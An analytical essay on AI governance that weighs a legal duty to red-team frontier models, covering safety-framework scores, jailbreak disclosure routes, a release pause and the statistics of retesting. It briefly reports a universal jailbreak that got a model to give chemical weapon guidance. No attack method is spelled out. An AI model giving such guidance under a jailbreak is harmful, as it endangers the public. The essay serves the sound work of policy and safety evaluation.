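Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists internal and external red-teaming among the company's methods. OpenAI has built an AI attacker called GPT-Red, which learns by attacking other models while they learn to defend themselves. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI said this training had made GPT-5.6 its most robust release yet.

Companies' written promises are weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

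These scores measure what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that. But the wording matters under laws like California's, which hold a developer to its own framework. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes those commitments very hard to break.

Developers also differ widely in how they treat outsiders who find jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the ways to report a jailbreak and cites the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades for how well each company assesses risk. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies.

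| Developer | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bug bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, with a confidentiality agreement; open program for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, with a confidentiality agreement | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | C+ |
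| Meta | No dedicated route | D+ |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | D- |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* presents the company's latest measures as first steps toward a framework that he wants Congress to make law. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause covers "some" frontier models and will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced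 AI models to improve safety* describes the pause as covering new advanced models in general.

Anthropic's pause shows that a developer can hold back a model without a legal order. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Investors don't seem to have minded the "costly delays" Amodei wrote of. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), although a single day's price change can have many causes.

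Yet Anthropic alone decides what the higher standard is and when its filters meet it, and it could end the pause at any time. The pause also doesn't bind other companies, though those with weaker filters have even more reason to wait if Anthropic is right that its own aren't good enough for its next models. Anthropic warned in its February 2026 safety policy, quoted by Futurism, that if one developer paused development alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of that policy, objected that it contained no gate that a model had to pass before release. If so, the November pause depended on the judgment of the company's current managers.

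Amodei also thinks voluntary commitments are not enough. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further, arguing that a company's moral concerns and its financial interests can't be aligned. As evidence, Karpf notes that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay its stock market launch. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The pause is therefore better evidence that holding back is feasible than that law is unnecessary.

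### The case for a duty

In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Trump administration to screen frontier models for hacking and weapons abilities before release. Companies whose models failed would be ineligible for government contracts, CNA reported. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. The penalty would work best on companies that want government business, because a company that relies on consumer subscriptions might prefer to lose the contracts.

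The main attraction of a legal duty is that it would cover developers who would otherwise do little. FAR.AI found very large differences in what it costs to jailbreak different companies' models. It could measure these differences without legal powers, but it can't make the weaker companies catch up. Hatheway argues that a safety regime shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge, and that model reviews without consequences aren't meaningful oversight.

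A duty could also give outsiders a right of access. Outside safety testing still relies on companies' voluntary cooperation (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026), so a company can turn away a tester who has embarrassed it. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the big developers, finds that they dispute how serious its findings are, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't promise to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the promise but reports that the evaluators have received less access than promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Companies could still raise this concern if outsiders had a legal right of access, but they would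 no longer be the only ones deciding whether it justifies a restriction.

Common rules would make results easier to compare. Developers now grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a flaw one company ranks as most severe might barely interest another. A company that reports few successful attacks may also have hired weak attackers. If a law required every developer to use the same kind of attacker, testing hours and scoring, customers and regulators could better judge whether a good result came from strong safeguards or an easy test.

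Supporters also expect that a legal duty would create the profession it needs. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the proposed FRONTIER Act would make independent verification a field of its own, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, who currently have no trusted outside assessment to base prices on. Guaranteed demand would probably attract people, but they would still need years to learn the work.

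In June, Amodei made a similar case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they may carry passengers. He proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic might gain from such a law if it burdened competitors more, but the law would also let officials block Anthropic's own products.

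### The case against

Opponents and even some supporters fear that companies would test only what the rule names. Amodei says Anthropic earlier preferred transparency laws because rules written too soon might have imposed "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the main dangers. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough. But to protect companies from arbitrary or political decisions, his proposal would let the government block a model only because of the four listed risks. That limit would also prevent officials from blocking a model because of a fifth risk. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers make almost no commitment to look for unknown risks, and a law with a fixed list would give them no reason to start.

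Companies could also write reports mainly to satisfy the regulator. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for California's law and kept a separate policy of its own, and he interprets the first as written for the law and the second as "for real". A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, but a regulator who sees only the one written for the law may learn little about how the company makes decisions.

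Another objection is that attackers would change their methods while the law stood still. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. It supports California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. This should produce the knowledge that a stricter law would need.

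A fixed list of attacks could quickly go out of date. OpenAI's researchers say that GPT-Red came up with types of attack nobody had seen before, which a list written a month earlier would have omitted. Brundage and colleagues propose that rules set the goals and auditors choose the methods, which would help. But auditors would need to know the latest methods, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one federal proposal relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. If Congress overrode state laws before those methods were developed, there could be a period with neither the state laws nor the methods in place.

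A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told an Illinois committee in May that the state's audit requirement would have private actors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to WTOP. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, sees the opposite weakness, which is that auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer could comply and still release something dangerous.

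Satisfying both critics is hard. An auditor who only compares test logs with a written promise needs little discretion but may approve a dangerous model. One who must decide whether the model is safe enough could stop it, but would have to make the kind of judgment TechNet fears. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers contested judgments unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, but still wants the government to be able to block models because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

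Officials won't necessarily make better judgments than private firms. Under President Trump's voluntary testing scheme, the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centers as assessors because they don't depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

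Finally, a company that passed could tell a court after an accident that it had done everything the law required. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, does not want compliance with AI legislation to protect companies from liability if they failed to take reasonable care. But liability can also discourage testing, because a record of a known jailbreak might later help someone sue. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect this is one reason companies ignore reports. A duty to look for flaws and record every finding would make it less attractive for companies to plead ignorance.

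David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, thinks the problem lies in the companies' culture, at a deeper level than particular rules or new laws. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game a rule will always manage it, but wants laws as well as a better culture. The problem of culture is a reason not to expect too much of a mandate, but a weak reason to have none, since companies with a poor safety culture are also the least likely to test thoroughly voluntarily.

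### From a finding to assurance

A red team's report needs to be judged against a claim that the developer committed to before the test. Suppose a developer claims that, with its chatbot's safeguards in place, fewer than one in ten jailbreaking specialists, each working alone for 40 hours, will get usable help with a biological weapon. If the developer could write the claim after the test, it could narrow the claim to fit the results, for instance by excluding uploaded images if the testers had succeeded with those. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, likewise urge researchers to test against clear safety specifications and to imitate realistic attackers.

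Twenty specialists then attack the chatbot, and three succeed. The claim has failed, so the developer has to repair the safeguards. It blocks the three methods, looks for the weakness that let them work, and checks that the chatbot still answers harmless biology questions.

The next step is an independent retest by new specialists, who have to start from the beginning with requests that the developer hasn't seen. Replaying the three old attacks would show only whether the developer had blocked those three. If at least one in ten such specialists could still succeed, the chance of 29 in a row failing would be less than 5%. The developer therefore needs 29 campaigns without a success, or 1,160 hours of attacks, to support its claim with 95% confidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without this kind of confirmation.

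Keeping the new requests secret is difficult because testers normally send them through the developer's own systems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini with requests that Google couldn't see. Secure hardware also kept Google's secrets from the auditors. The auditors still had to trust Google for part of the process, but the pilot suggests that a developer could be retested without seeing the requests.

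Allowing more retests also makes a lucky pass more likely. If one in ten specialists can break the system and the developer's repairs never improve it, the system has a 4.7% chance of passing any one retest by luck. Over ten retests, the chance that it passes at least once is 38%. The developer should therefore have to report every round, and the regulator should require a larger test after repeated failures.

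Once the chatbot is on the market, the developer watches for misuse and gives outsiders a way to report jailbreaks. If somebody breaks it in five hours, the developer has to investigate, even if all 29 specialists failed. The test result should also expire, perhaps after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its filters or if a powerful new attack method appears. After that, the developer can no longer cite it as evidence about the current product.

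### What a safety case adds

After all these steps, the developer has supported only one of the several claims needed to show that the product is acceptably safe. A safety case sets out how these claims fit together. Stelling and colleagues list three common kinds of argument: the model lacks the dangerous ability, other measures prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Red-teaming of safeguards mainly supports the second.

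In the biology example, the safety case might rest on five claims:

- Specialists can't easily get past the chatbot's safeguards.
- The same safeguards cover file uploads and the interface for business customers.
- Staff notice and ban users who keep trying.
- Thieves can't copy the model's weights and run it without safeguards.
- The developer will test again when the product changes.

The 29 clean campaigns support only the first claim. To show that thieves can't copy the weights, the developer also needs evidence from security tests of its own network. To check the last claim, an auditor would look at budgets, decision records and who has the authority to stop a release.

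A safety case can also show how much doubt remains. If each of the five claims had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 77% chance that all five were true. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the claims may tend to be true or false together and nobody can measure most of these probabilities well.

The developer could instead argue that the model knows too little biology to be dangerous. Red-teaming would then matter less, but the developer would need convincing evidence of what the model can't do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can't rule out that it has more. It concludes that tests shouldn't be the main way of ensuring safety. A safety case makes it easier to see where a developer has relied too heavily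 on tests, though it can still be wrong if the developer has overlooked a route to harm.

### Two rules compared

A legislature could require red-teaming without elaboration or specify it in detail. The detailed rule below is an illustration based on the biology example.

| | "Conduct red-teaming" | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | None | Fewer than one in ten specialists can get usable help with a biological weapon |
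| Attacker | Anyone | 29 qualified outside specialists, working separately for 40 hours each |
| Access | Whatever the company offers | The version for release, plus an unguarded version as a positive control |
| Reporting | None | Every round to the regulator, with a public summary |
| If an attack succeeds | Nothing | No release until the company repairs the flaw and passes a retest by new specialists |
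| Expiry | Never | After six months, or sooner after a significant change |

A company could satisfy the short rule in an afternoon by asking two employees to spend four hours each trying well-known jailbreaks on an early version of the model. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5, so these employees would probably find nothing even if they were just as skilled. The company would then have learned only that the early version resisted well-known jailbreaks for half a day. If the employees did find something, the company could release the model anyway. In both cases it could truthfully announce that it had red-teamed the model.

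The company would learn much more under the detailed rule, but the rule could still fail. It might be based on the wrong kind of attacker. If real criminals work for 80 hours or use an automated tool, 29 failures at 40 hours are weak evidence of whether those criminals would succeed. The company might also put all its effort into biology and neglect other harms, as some developers already seem to do.

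The pass mark would sometimes stop acceptable models. A chatbot that only one specialist in 100 could break would fail the 29-campaign test about 25% of the time. The regulator could reduce this to about 8% by requiring 46 campaigns and allowing one successful attack, but the testing would take 1,840 hours. The company would still have to fix the flaw behind that attack, because one working jailbreak can spread to thousands of people.

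The rule might also require more testers than exist. Testing 30 models a year for four risks would take about 79 people working full-time, even if every model passed the first time. If the 29 specialists had all learned the same methods, they would provide much less evidence than 29 independent attackers.

An earlier proposal, *Safety standards*, would require the company to spend a minimum sum on outside auditors over a fixed number of months. If the auditors found a specified kind of hazard, the company would have to try to fix it and then undergo another round of auditing. A spending minimum is easier to enforce than a standard of skill, since an official can check an invoice. But a company could meet it by paying a weak team a great deal.

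A regulator could also undermine a well-written rule by granting exemptions whenever a popular product was due for release. Publishing the reasons for each exemption would make this harder. To keep the tests from narrowing, the regulator could reserve some of the hours, perhaps a fifth, for attacks the testers choose, including ones that test for harms the rule doesn't name. The results would not count toward the pass mark, so the company would gain nothing by preparing for these attacks, but it would have to report and fix whatever the testers found.
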